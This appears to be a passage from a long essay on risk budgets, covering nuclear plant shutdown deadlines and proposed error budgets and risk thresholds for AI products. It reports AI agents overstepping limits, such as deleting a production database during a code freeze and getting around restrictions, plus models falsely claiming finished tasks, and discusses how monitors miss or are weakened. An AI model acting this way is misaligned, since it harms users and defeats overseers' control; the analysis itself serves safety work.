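Having an outside supervisor is not enough to solve this problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, JPMorgan's main banking regulator, received routine reports showing both the January breaches and the sudden fall in VaR, but Senate investigators found that it raised no objection at the time. In September 2013, more than a year after the losses, JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators. The Basel penalty is much smaller and fairly slow, but it takes effect even if nobody at the bank agrees that something is wrong and no regulator notices a warning sign in a report.

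## Shutdown deadlines at US nuclear plants

When a piece of safety equipment breaks at a US nuclear plant, the operating company may keep the reactor running for a limited time. If engineers have not repaired the equipment by then, the company must shut the reactor down. These deadlines, called completion times, limit how long a plant can stay in a hazard state. For example, a reactor with a broken emergency generator runs normally but could be in serious trouble if its outside power also failed. The operators of about two-thirds of American reactors now have permission to calculate some of their deadlines from the probability of a severe accident. This gives them a risk budget, an allowance of risk that they use up over time, for an event too rare to measure by counting.

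### Fixed and calculated deadlines

Each plant's operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, includes the deadlines. Safety systems often have two identical units, and either can do the job alone. In the NRC's standard example, one unit breaks and the company has seven days to restore it. If the company misses that deadline, operators have six hours to stop the nuclear reaction and 36 hours to cool the reactor down.

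An NRC task group acknowledged in 1983 that these deadlines came from engineering judgment. A fixed deadline also depends little on what else is out of service, although a broken pump matters more when another pump is under repair. In 2006 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, drafted guidance for a more flexible deadline as an alternative to the fixed ones. The NRC approved the final version, NEI 06-09, in May 2007.

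The calculation uses the core damage frequency, which is the estimated chance per year of an accident that damages the reactor's fuel. This rises when safety equipment is out of service. EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026), from the electricity industry's research institute, multiplies the increase by the time it lasts to get the added probability of core damage. NEI 06-09 limits that probability to 1 in 100,000, so the deadline is:

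allowed time = permitted added probability ÷ added yearly risk

If a broken generator adds 5 in 10,000 a year to the risk, the company has:

0.00001 ÷ 0.0005 = 0.02 years, or 7.3 days

The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving each plant's application, confirms this limit and gives several others. No calculated deadline may exceed 30 days. When a plant has used a tenth of the permitted probability, it must take precautions, such as postponing other risky work. A company may not deliberately raise a plant's total risk of core damage above 1 in 1,000 a year, though an unexpected failure may do so.

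| Added risk of core damage | Precautions required after | Result of the formula | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 3.7 days | 36.5 days | 30 days |
| 5 in 10,000 a year | 17.5 hours | 7.3 days | 7.3 days |
| 10 in 10,000 a year | 8.8 hours | 3.7 days | 3.7 days, after an unexpected failure only |

A separate limit of 1 in 1,000,000 applies to the added probability of a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. The company has to meet both limits. The release limit gives the shorter deadline if more than a tenth of the added core damage risk comes from accidents that cause such a release. If the broken generator also added 8 in 100,000 a year to the risk of a large early release, the deadline would fall from 7.3 days to 4.6.

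The company must recalculate when the plant's condition changes, within 12 hours if the change was unexpected. If another fault doubles the added risk four days into the 7.3-day outage, the plant has used 55% of its allowance, and the rest will last about 40 hours instead of 3.3 days. This is much like a rising burn rate in an error budget, except that nothing has yet gone wrong for anyone outside the plant.

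A calculated deadline can extend a fixed one but can't shorten it. If the fixed deadline is seven days and the formula gives four, the company still has seven. The company can't use the formula when a system has lost the ability to do its job, such as when both of its units are broken.

Each outage gets a new allowance, so repeated repairs could add a lot of risk. At least every two years, the company therefore adds up the risk from time spent beyond the fixed deadlines. The yearly average must stay below 1 in 100,000. With a fixed deadline of three days, one full 7.3-day outage would use 59% of that limit, and a second in the same year would exceed it. The company would then have to take corrective action to reduce future risk, but it would not automatically have to shut down the plant.

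### Why counting accidents isn't enough

Google can check a 99.9% target by counting failed requests, but the nuclear industry can't use a long record without accidents to check a probability of 1 in 100,000, however reassuring that record may look.

If the chance of an accident during each outage is *p*, and outages are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence, a statistician sets this equal to 5%:

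(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 outages without an accident, the true probability could still be as high as 3%. To show that it was below 1 in 100,000, the industry would need 300,000 similar outages without an accident. The NRC has 95 reactors under its regular oversight, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. At one such outage per reactor each year, 300,000 outages would take more than 3,000 years.

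Even that record would give only an average, so an engineer couldn't use it to work out how much more dangerous it is to lose a generator while a pump is already under repair.

### How a plant estimates the risk

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates a plant's risk of core damage using the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough to count. Engineers start with an event that could lead to an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and draw an event tree that branches according to whether each safety system works. They estimate the probability at each branch from records of how often the system's parts fail and models of how operators are likely to respond. Then they multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the results for the paths that end in core damage.

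The table shows one path with invented figures. The plant has two emergency generators, each of which fails 5% of the time when needed.

| Event | Both generators available | One under repair |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails | 0.05 a year | 0.05 a year |
| No generator works | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Operators can't restore power in time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Core damage | 0.000025 a year | 0.0005 a year |

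Repairing one generator adds 0.000475 a year to the risk, so the company has about 7.7 days to finish. A real assessment includes many more paths.

Multiplying the two generators' failure rates assumes that they fail independently, but the same bad fuel or faulty part could disable both. If one generator has just broken for an unknown reason, the other may be less reliable than its record suggests. If its failure rate were 10% instead of 5%, the deadline would fall from 7.7 days to 3.7. If engineers have not ruled out a shared fault by the fixed deadline, the NRC requires the company either to include the extra risk in the calculation or to take measures to protect the remaining equipment.

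The NRC expects an assessment to cover fires and floods inside the plant as well as equipment failures. Plants without a full model for earthquakes and other outside hazards may use a deliberately pessimistic estimate instead. The calculated deadlines apply only in operating states that the model covers, so they generally don't apply to a reactor that is already shut down and cold. Sabotage and unnoticed design errors are harder to include because there is little basis for giving them a probability. The method depends on long records of how parts fail, which is one reason it may be hard to apply to AI models.

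### Objections to the method

One general objection to PRA is that it can lead people to concentrate on dangers they can quantify and neglect the rest. The NRC addressed this in a 1995 policy, under which PRA should complement its older engineering rules, not replace them. A plant still needs several independent layers of protection, however low its calculated risk, so a company can't use PRA to avoid a shutdown when a whole safety system has failed.

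The NRC also argues that most errors in the model don't change a calculated deadline much, because they tend to affect the normal plant and the plant under repair in similar ways. This is true for parts of the model unrelated to the broken equipment, which cancel out when one risk is subtracted from the other, but not for the parts that matter most during the repair. In the example above, if outside power failed twice as often as engineers thought, both risks would double, and so would the difference between them. The correct deadline would then be 3.8 days instead of 7.7.

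NRC staff criticized an early draft of the industry's guidance, pointing out that a plant with a 30-day deadline would not need to take any precautions for the first three days. Under the final guidance, a company that expects planned work to take more than one-tenth of the time allowed must take precautions as early as is appropriate.

A later version of the scheme, described in the NRC's *Proposed Model Safety Evaluation for Plant-Specific Adoption*, would have let companies calculate a deadline after every unit in a safety system failed unexpectedly, as long as at least one unit still counted as able to do its job in the risk model. The ordinary rules required an immediate shutdown in such cases. In November 2016 the NRC suspended its approval of this version because of concerns its staff identified while reviewing plants' applications. The 2018 version excludes these cases.

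Companies mostly use such methods to get more time. The NRC's guide to such changes, *RG 1.177*, notes that the proposals typically relaxed deadlines or made tests less frequent. But NRC staff told an advisory committee in 2007 that the calculated deadlines enhance safety. The deadlines could do this even while allowing longer repairs, because a company that wants the extra time has to examine the state of the whole plant and take precautions. Nobody can confirm the improvement by comparing accident rates, for the same reason that nobody can check the original probability by counting.

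### Who can grant relief

A company that is about to miss a deadline can ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the agency agrees not to enforce the deadline for a short time. The head of the relevant NRC regional office, or an acting deputy or division director, decides whether to grant it but needs the agreement of managers at headquarters.

The NRC's *Enforcement Manual, Appendix F, Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019) explains why the agency sometimes agrees. A reactor is safest when it is fully shut down or running at power, and moving between the two can add risk. Stopping a reactor for a repair that needs only a few more hours might therefore make an accident more likely. A launch freeze seldom poses this problem, because a service can usually keep running without new features.

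The company has to show that it understands the fault, could not reasonably have avoided the situation and will offset the extra risk. It can't use the procedure for planned maintenance or after it has broken the terms of its licence. NRC staff assess the risk themselves and check the company's claims as far as they can. The deadline still applies while they decide, so a company that hasn't made its case in time must begin to shut down.

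Requests for more than five days should be rare. The guideline for the added probability of core damage is 1 in 2,000,000, a twentieth of what a calculated deadline permits. A plant with an added risk of 5 in 10,000 a year would reach that threshold in less than nine hours. The guideline isn't a strict limit, and the company can offer other arguments that the extra risk is minimal. The NRC expects plants with calculated deadlines to need this relief only in exceptional cases, because they have already had extra time.

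Companies rarely request enforcement discretion. The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Notices of Enforcement Discretion* reports an average of four requests a year, and NRC (2026) still uses that estimate. With 95 reactors, this is about one request per reactor every 24 years. The average counts requests, so the number granted may be lower. It also leaves out emergency licence amendments, which the NRC prefers when there is time, so it understates how often companies get some form of exception.

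In May 1994 the NRC found that its staff had applied its policy on these requests inconsistently, and it set up a team to review the policy. Even so, a regulator outside the company makes the decision. At JPMorgan, the executives who approved the higher trading limit worked for the bank that wanted to exceed the old one.

### Licences, inspectors and approved models

The deadline is binding because it is a condition of the plant's licence. A company that keeps the reactor running past the deadline without permission violates its licence, and the NRC can take enforcement action. The plant's safety engineers therefore don't need an executive to back them against the managers responsible for producing electricity.

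The company still calculates the deadline, and it earns more if the deadline is longer. The NRC limits this temptation by reviewing the risk model before it allows a plant to calculate deadlines. Outside engineers also check the model against industry standards. The licence then requires the company to use NRC-approved methods and to ask permission before using any others. JPMorgan's traders could not have switched to a more convenient model within days under such a rule.

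Companies can update the data in an approved model without seeking approval each time, which they need to do as the plant and its equipment change. An optimistic failure rate could therefore still lengthen a deadline. A company would find it harder to loosen the overall goal, a core damage risk below 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC sets that figure and has not changed it since a 1997 draft, according to the agency's Office of the Inspector General (NRC OIG, 2026).

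The scheme is now common. By September 2025, the NRC had received applications for 71 reactors. It had approved 65 and was reviewing the other six, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*.

The NRC also stations resident inspectors at every operating reactor. They can see for themselves whether equipment is working, and when a company asks for relief, the senior inspector helps check its account. Google's SREs have a similar view of the services they run, but the inspectors don't work for the company whose reactor they may help shut down.

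In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that will cut safety inspection resources by about 38%, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC will keep at least two resident inspectors at each operating reactor, but will do its main engineering inspection only every three years. It will also send smaller teams, less often, to check how companies find and correct problems. The agency points to the good safety record of existing plants and wants to concentrate on the most important risks. The deadlines remain in force, but inspectors will have fewer opportunities to notice when a company's risk model no longer matches its plant.

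## A budget for the everyday failures of AI products

Reactor core damage is so rare that nuclear engineers estimate its probability instead of counting cases. AI products fail far more often. A chatbot may explain how to make something dangerous, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks such as sending email or editing files) may do something its user never allowed. A company with millions of users could count such failures and set an error budget for them, as Google does for failed requests. At least three proposals from 2026 contain parts of this idea, but none is a rule that an AI developer applies to its own launches.

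### What a company could count

| Failure, per million uses | How a company could detect it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Reviewers compare a sample of conversations with the company's content rules | The right rules differ between users |
| Deceptive statements | A second model compares what the first one told the user with its reasoning and its record of actions | An honest mistake can look the same |
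| Unauthorised actions by agents | A monitor compares the agent's actions with its permissions | Permissions may be vague or contradictory |
| Privacy leaks | Software searches answers for personal data, such as phone numbers | The same data may be private in one conversation and public in another |

Safety staff often disagree about what counts as a failure, whereas SREs seldom have to debate whether a web request failed. On Google's SRE podcast, a technical lead on the company's Gemini models calls the definition of safety "squishy" and asks whether a model that flatters its users has a safety problem or a quality problem. A hospital may need medical answers that a company would withhold from children. A product team whose launch depends on the number of safety failures will prefer to call a doubtful case a quality problem. Google's product manager for model safety adds that users' ratings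 and social media posts give a very partial view of what people experience.

Unauthorised actions are probably the best place to start, because a company can compare what the agent did with what it had permission to do. The log may still be misleading. AAIF's *How to Build Reliable AI Agent Systems for Production* gives the example of a customer who asks for a new address on account 123. A typo in the support ticket leads the agent to change account 132 instead, and the customer database records a success.

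The company also has to decide whether one use means one action or one task, because a strict limit on failures per action can still allow failures in many tasks. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions to complete a task, and 1% of its actions are unauthorised. If these occur independently, about 40% of tasks (1 − 0.99^50) will include at least one unauthorised action.

### Proposals for AI safety budgets

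Dave Rensin, then a senior engineering director at Google, argued in 2019 that error budgets could work outside engineering. In a talk transcribed in The Chief I/O's *Learn How to Apply SRE Outside of Engineering with Dave Rensin*, he suggested that a marketing department could measure its minutes of bad publicity as a share of all its publicity, adjusted for how many people each item reached. A legal department could count lawsuits against its error budget. Rensin knew of no company, including Google, that set SLOs for its publicity. He had found it easier to think of things to measure than to decide what should happen when the results were bad, and he admitted that he had no good policy for a company that was sued too often.

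*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes an early call for something similar in AI. Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, imagined hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and "acceptable error tolerances" for different areas of use. Such a tolerance would be an SLO, but it would give anyone leverage only if exceeding it had a consequence.

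Microsoft has built the consequence into its Agent Governance Toolkit, free software for companies that run agents. If more than 1% of an agent's actions break policy, the toolkit automatically restricts what the agent can do until it recovers, according to mosiddi's *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), a post on a Microsoft blog. In Microsoft's tutorial *Agent Reliability Engineering*, the company that runs the agent can choose whether to slow it down or cut it off when its budget runs out. The tutorial's standard indicators include speed, cost, factual accuracy and user ratings, but none for harmful answers.

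Microsoft's own examples differ widely on how much failure to tolerate. *Agent SRE*, the page for the toolkit's error-budget component, suggests a target of 100% compliance with policy, which leaves a budget of zero. One of its sample configurations automatically withdraws a new version of an agent after a single violation. This is a kind of launch rule, but it applies to customers' agents, and the customers choose the numbers.

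*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies the usual formula to an agent's decisions, counting policy breaches, actions outside the agent's permitted scope, actions based on invented information, and cost overruns. As the budget shrinks, the agent must refer more decisions to people, and once the budget is gone, the company stops giving it more autonomy. The company's central platform enforces this, not the team that built the agent. Few companies are likely to have such a system. The paper scored 35 public deployments of agents on its own five-level maturity scale, and all of them fell in the lowest band.

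Both schemes restrict the agent, whereas Google's rule restricts the developers. Changes cause most outages at Google, so a launch freeze removes the main cause, but an agent that already misbehaves will keep misbehaving during a freeze. Restricting the agent reduces the harm immediately. It also puts some pressure on the product team, because an agent that keeps asking for permission is less useful to customers.

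### The failure budget in *Evaluation Blindness*

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a budget for all kinds of failure in AI products, including safety failures. Its title refers to failures that a company's own measurements can't detect. Each use of AI belongs to a risk class, and each class has a limit on severity-weighted failures per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts as 3 points, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The last column of the table follows from these weights.

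| Risk class | Example | Limit, in points per 1,000 requests | Critical failures allowed per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage | 1 | 33 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbot | 5 | 166 |
| Internal productivity | Document summaries | 20 | 666 |
| Experimental | Research prototypes | 100 | 3,333 |

The share of the budget used is:

share used = points ÷ (requests ÷ 1,000) ÷ limit × 100%

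A service is "healthy" below 50%, "elevated" from 50% to 80%, "warning" from 80% to 100%, and "breached" above that.

Bajaj's worked example contains a mistake. A credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one high-severity one, for a total of 5 points. The formula gives 5 ÷ 100 ÷ 1, or 5% of the budget, which is healthy, but Bajaj's table shows 50% and the status "warning". With 10,000 requests, 50% would be correct, but the status should still be "elevated". The table's figure for a chatbot, 0.16%, is correct.

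Unlike the error in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, this one makes the service look worse than it is, so a product team that lost a launch because of it would soon check the arithmetic.

The weights are a more serious problem because six low-severity failures count as much as one critical failure. A medical triage service could make 33 critical errors in every 100,000 requests without exceeding its budget. Bajaj says the limit for this class is consistent with the Basel rules on model risk, but cites a European Union regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. The limits are better understood as one author's starting point than as an established standard.

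Bajaj wants legal, compliance, product and engineering staff to agree on the risk class before anyone chooses a model. They should also discuss what would follow a breach, which Bajaj doesn't prescribe. Google warns in its workbook that unless a company commits in writing to using the error budget for decisions, its SLO will be just another reporting metric.

### Rates that companies already publish

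Some AI developers already publish figures that could serve as indicators. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's reasoning version was deceptive in 2.1% of its responses, compared with 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. Examples of deception included claiming to have finished a task when it had not. OpenAI measured this on a large set of conversations chosen to represent real use of ChatGPT.

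OpenAI has since published results from monitoring the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, an automated monitor covered tens of millions of agent sessions over five months. The latest version reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and assigns it a category and a severity. No real session reached the highest severity. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting around restrictions and deceiving users, each affected less than 1% of traffic.

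That is a loose limit, since 1% of 20 million sessions would be 200,000. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported, and others they had missed. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish what share of all incidents the monitor catches, because some may have escaped both.

YouTube has a longer record with a similar measure, the violative view rate, which is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. In April 2021 YouTube put the rate at 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. Reviewers judge a sample of the videos people watched, including some that YouTube later removed, so the rate doesn't depend on how many violations its automatic filters catch. YouTube presents the figure as evidence of progress, but it has not reported ever stopping a launch because the rate was too high.

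These rates can't be compared, because each company defines and measures its own failures. But they show that a company can count the more common failures of a product at scale. A sample of 10,000 YouTube views contains about 17 violations, which is enough for a rough estimate. A random sample finds almost no failures that happen only a few times in a million uses, so the company has to rely on an automated monitor for those.

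### A one-page policy for an imagined agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that manages its customers' email, files and purchases, and completes 10 million tasks a month. A policy modelled on Thurgood's might look like this:

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| What counts | The agent sends, changes, deletes or buys something that neither the user nor the customer's settings allowed. A reviewer must confirm each case. Attempts that a safeguard blocks don't count. |
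| Budget | 10 confirmed cases per million tasks over the past 30 days, or 100 at the current volume. |
| Who sets it | The head of product, with advice from the safety team and the chief executive's approval. Nobody may raise it during a freeze. |
| Who measures it | The safety team runs the monitor and confirms cases. The product team may appeal to a reviewer outside both teams. |
| At 50 cases | The product team assigns two engineers to the most common cause. |
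| At 100 cases | The company releases no new features, permissions or models, except fixes, until the count is below 100. The agent must ask users before it takes the kind of action that caused the most cases. |
| Severe cases | If the agent irreversibly deletes a customer's data or disables its own monitor, the company switches off the feature involved at once, however much budget is left. |
| Override | Only the chief executive may grant one, in writing and at most twice a year. The board receives a copy. |

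Severe cases have their own rule because weighting handles them badly. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's production database in July 2025, during a code freeze, after acknowledging an instruction not to touch it. With Bajaj's weights and a budget of 100 points, the imagined company could lose 33 databases a month and keep launching. It could raise the weight of a deleted database to 100 points, so that one deletion would use up the budget, but a separate rule has the same effect and is easier to explain.

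No software enforced the code freeze in that incident, and the agent didn't follow the instruction it was given. So when the imagined agent reaches 100 cases, the company has to remove the agent's permission, because telling it to ask first may not work.

### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose the agent takes exactly 100 unauthorised actions in a month. The monitor catches 70% of them, but it also wrongly flags one task in 10,000:

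real cases flagged = 100 × 0.70 = 70

false alarms = 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000

Only 70 of the 1,070 alarms, or 6.5%, are real. If the company counted every alarm, it would appear to be more than ten times over its budget. Even a perfect agent would set off about 1,000 false alarms a month, so the company could never launch anything. People therefore have to confirm each one. At 15 minutes each, 1,070 alarms would take about 268 hours a month, which is less than two full-time jobs.

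Some alarms will be hard to judge. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a model that OpenAI had told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, although the task's instructions called for posting them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. An agent that posted to GitHub would be disobeying the company that ran it, though it might seem to have had permission. The company's instruction should probably take priority. Whatever reviewers decide, they need to write it down and apply it to later cases, or their decisions may start to depend on how much budget is left.

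Confirming alerts removes the false alarms but does not recover the 30 cases the monitor missed. The official count is 70, so the product team seems to have 30 left in its budget, although the agent has already reached the limit of 100. At this detection rate, the budget runs out only after about 143 real cases (100 ÷ 0.7).

The effect is larger when behaviour suddenly gets worse, which is a realistic concern for AI products. alexcloudstar, in *AI Agent Reliability Engineering in 2026*, points out that agents' failures are not independent, since an update to the underlying model can affect many tasks at once. Suppose the imagined agent normally takes two unauthorised actions a day, and a new model raises this to ten. With a monitor that catches 70%, the confirmed count starts at 42. It then rises by 5.6 a day, as seven new cases replace 1.4 old ones, and reaches 100 on day 11. Other monitors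 give very different results:

| Share of cases the monitor catches | Day on which the freeze begins | Real cases in the past 30 days by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100 |
| 70% | 11 | 143 |
| 35% | 29 | 286 |
| 20% | Never | The total levels off at 300 |

If the monitor catches less than a third of the failures, the freeze never begins, even though the agent's failure rate settles at three times its limit.

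With the 70% monitor, the company might go back to the old model on day 11. The bad days wouldn't begin to drop out of the count until day 31, so launches would stop for nearly three weeks. If the company can't go back, how long the freeze lasts depends on how quickly it can correct the new model. The technical lead on Google's podcast says that blocking the exact wording of a harmful request is very quick but easy to get around. Training a model on one specific problem takes a few hours, plus a few more to release the result, while a broader round of additional training takes weeks.

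The confirmed cases can help with this work. OpenAI built tests from incidents involving one of its models and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use.

### Who should own the monitor

A product team that ran its own monitor could delay a freeze by weeks without changing the agent, whether through dishonesty or neglect. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which 67 monitoring checks had done nothing for months because each was executing an empty command. Improving the monitor would also count against the product team. If engineers raised the share of cases it catches from 35% to 70%, the confirmed count would double even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

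The safety team should therefore own the monitor, and the policy should also correct the count for missed cases:

estimated cases = confirmed cases ÷ share of cases the monitor catches

In the month with 100 real cases, this gives 70 ÷ 0.7 = 100. A monitor that caught only 35% would also give 100 on average, so nobody would gain from weakening it. After the switch to the worse model, the freeze would begin around day 5 with either monitor if the company knew how much each one missed.

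That share is hard to measure. The 30 missed cases are spread among 10 million tasks, so reviewers would have to read about 333,000 unflagged tasks to find one, which makes a random sample like YouTube's impractical. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes engineers who plant violations to test whether their monitors detect them. If the safety team planted 200 and the monitor caught 140, the estimated share would be 70%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The 70 confirmed cases would then imply between 92 and 110 real ones. A team close to its limit could argue about that range for weeks, so the policy should set one detection rate for each quarter in advance.

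Planted cases will also resemble failures someone has already thought of, so the monitor probably catches a smaller share of real failures. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj examined, 19 set off no alert and came to light through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Those incidents were serious enough to reach courts, regulators or the press, so they don't give a reliable rate for ordinary failures. But they suggest that a monitor that catches 70% of failures would be fairly good.

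The company should test the restrictions as well as the monitor. *Bounded Loops* reports a defect, invisible from the outside, in its own system for limiting agents. It recommends asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces the limit. If none would, the company can't be sure that the limit works.

Giving the monitor to the safety team creates a smaller, opposite problem. The team has some reason to be strict, because each case it confirms increases its power over launches. The right of appeal in the draft policy partly addresses this. Someone outside both teams could also review a random sample of the decisions, including alarms the safety team dismissed.

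### Whether a budget permits harm

A budget of 100 unauthorised actions can sound like permission to harm 100 customers a month. Google's original argument for error budgets relied on failures that users could fix by reloading a page. A customer whose agent has bought the wrong thing or sent a private file to a stranger is worse off.

It also matters who accepts the risk. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, notes that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, and that the astronauts know this and still choose to go. MIRI contrasts risks to people on site with risks to nearby cities, which call for much more caution. The imagined agent's customers are somewhere in between, because they chose the product but may not know how often it goes wrong. The people who receive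 its mistaken emails never agreed to the risk.

The objection applies even more strongly to how SREs treat unused budget. In the talk published by The Chief I/O, Rensin says that a service that uses only 10 minutes of a budget of 30 bad minutes has wasted the other 20. By the same reasoning, a product team with 40 confirmed cases should take more risks until another 60 customers have suffered. A safety team should reject this reasoning and treat the budget only as an upper limit.

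The company could also lower the limit over time, for example from 100 cases to 70 the next year and 50 the year after. It should announce these reductions in advance, because if it lowered the limit only after a good year, the product team would have a reason not to do too well.

With those changes, a budget is easier to defend. The agent will sometimes fail with or without a limit, and a company that sets no limit has in effect accepted any number of failures. A limit of zero would be no better for a product with 10 million tasks a month, because it would freeze launches permanently or pressure reviewers not to confirm anything. Rensin argues that people held to an impossible standard end up lying about their results. *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* also cites a comparison of British building companies, which gave no sign that a zero-accident policy prevents serious accidents.

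The budget decides only when launches stop. The company still has to compensate customers for each mistake, and it should never use being within budget as a defence against a complaint. The policy also needs a limit for each customer, because all 100 cases could otherwise fall on one small business. Publishing the budget would let customers decide whether to accept the risk. The company's lawyers may well object, since a signed document that allows for 100 unauthorised actions a month would be awkward to defend in court.

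None of this answers the objection when the harm is something nobody can undo or compensate for. The draft policy has a separate rule for deleted data, but it takes effect after the first case. A rule like that would come too late for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

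## A budget for catastrophic risk from AI models

AI developers need to limit the risk of a catastrophe in advance, as nuclear plants do with core damage. Most large developers have published safety policies for this purpose, but the policies mainly set limits on what a model can do, not on how likely it is to cause a disaster.

### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and risk budgets

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The probability of a disastrous attack also depends on how many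 people would attempt one and how good the defences are, so Astra's abilities alone don't determine it.

A risk threshold directly limits the probability of a harm of a given severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

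Under a risk budget, such as the yearly limit on nuclear repairs, each activity leaves less room for the next. Suppose a company is considering two models that could each help someone carry out an attack that kills at least 1,000 people:

| Model | Added chance of such an attack | Passes a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year per model? | Left of a shared budget of 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
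| A | 0.8 in 10,000 a year | Yes | 0.2 in 10,000 |
| B | 0.7 in 10,000 a year | Yes | Nothing; 0.5 in 10,000 over |

Both models pass the threshold, but together they add 1.5 in 10,000 to the annual risk. With only a threshold, the company could release ten models like A and add 8 in 10,000. With a budget, it would have to strengthen B's safeguards until B added no more than 0.2 in 10,000, or withdraw A before releasing B.

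Adding the probabilities works here because they are small and the example treats the two risks as independent. The sum overstates the risk if the same attackers would use whichever model was available, and understates it if attackers could do more with both models than with either alone.

A shared limit allows one risk to be higher when the others are low, as US rules for rocket launches show. The rules used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk hardly changed, but a launch with risks of 50, 10 and 10 in a million would have broken the old rules and satisfies the new one.

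### The case for explicit risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argue that developers should say how much risk they will accept. Capability is only a proxy for what the public cares about. A company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may demand expensive safeguards against a small danger and weak ones against a larger danger. It can compare the two dangers by expressing both in expected deaths or dollars of damage.

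The paper acknowledges that the company could make that comparison without committing to a limit. Committing to one beforehand matters because a company that has already seen an estimate has a strong incentive to find it acceptable. Treynor Sloss gave much the same reason for agreeing on a reliability target before any launch was in dispute. A risk threshold also lets developers find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes particular ones may soon be out of date.

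However, a fixed limit gives companies a reason to lower their risk estimates instead. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit uncertainty in the estimates to produce artificially low figures. Something similar happened at JPMorgan when a new model halved the measured risk.

Because risk estimates are still so unreliable, they recommend using them mostly at one remove:

1. The company decides what probability of a given harm is acceptable.
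2. It maps the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. It estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without more safeguards.
4. It makes that level a capability threshold, and relies mainly on the threshold when it decides whether to release a model.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. If experts estimate that a model able to explain textbook biology adds 0.01 in 10,000, and one able to coach a beginner through a whole weapons project adds 3 in 10,000, the capability threshold should fall between those two levels of capability.

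Even then, the paper recommends that risk thresholds "inform" decisions rather than determine them. Exceeding one might oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to pay for more testing by outsiders. The company could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax if the model offered large benefits or there was good reason to distrust the estimate.

This is reasonable advice about an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it gives the safety team little leverage. A product team can always argue that the estimate is unreliable, and will often be right. The safety team would have to win that argument for each model, unless the company treated the capability threshold as binding.

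Since 2024, companies and lawmakers have mostly adopted the capability thresholds without the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an independent evaluator of AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of 12 published policies. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers define levels of risk by what models can do, and risk estimates are optional. California's law on large AI developers, SB 53, requires them to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. Developers don't have to state a maximum probability of harm under either provision.

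### CENTRY's additive budget

A recent proposal does use the word "budget". Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a program that would continually estimate the risk from an AI system and restrict the system when the risk became too high. They define risk as expected harm, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up:

*R* = Σ harm × probability

They then divide it among the system's datasets (*D*), hardware (*H*) and models (*M*), each of which has its own budget:

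*R* ≈ *R*(D) + *R*(H) + *R*(M)

*B* = *B*(D) + *B*(H) + *B*(M)

The system must keep each part within its own budget and the total within the overall limit. If the budgets are 4, 2 and 4 and the estimated risks are 5, 1 and 2, the total of 8 is below the limit of 10, but the datasets have a risk of 5 against a budget of 4. CENTRY would then change how the system uses its data. Banerjee and Raju call the division a working approximation, because the parts affect one another and it may not be possible to tell from behaviour alone which one is responsible.

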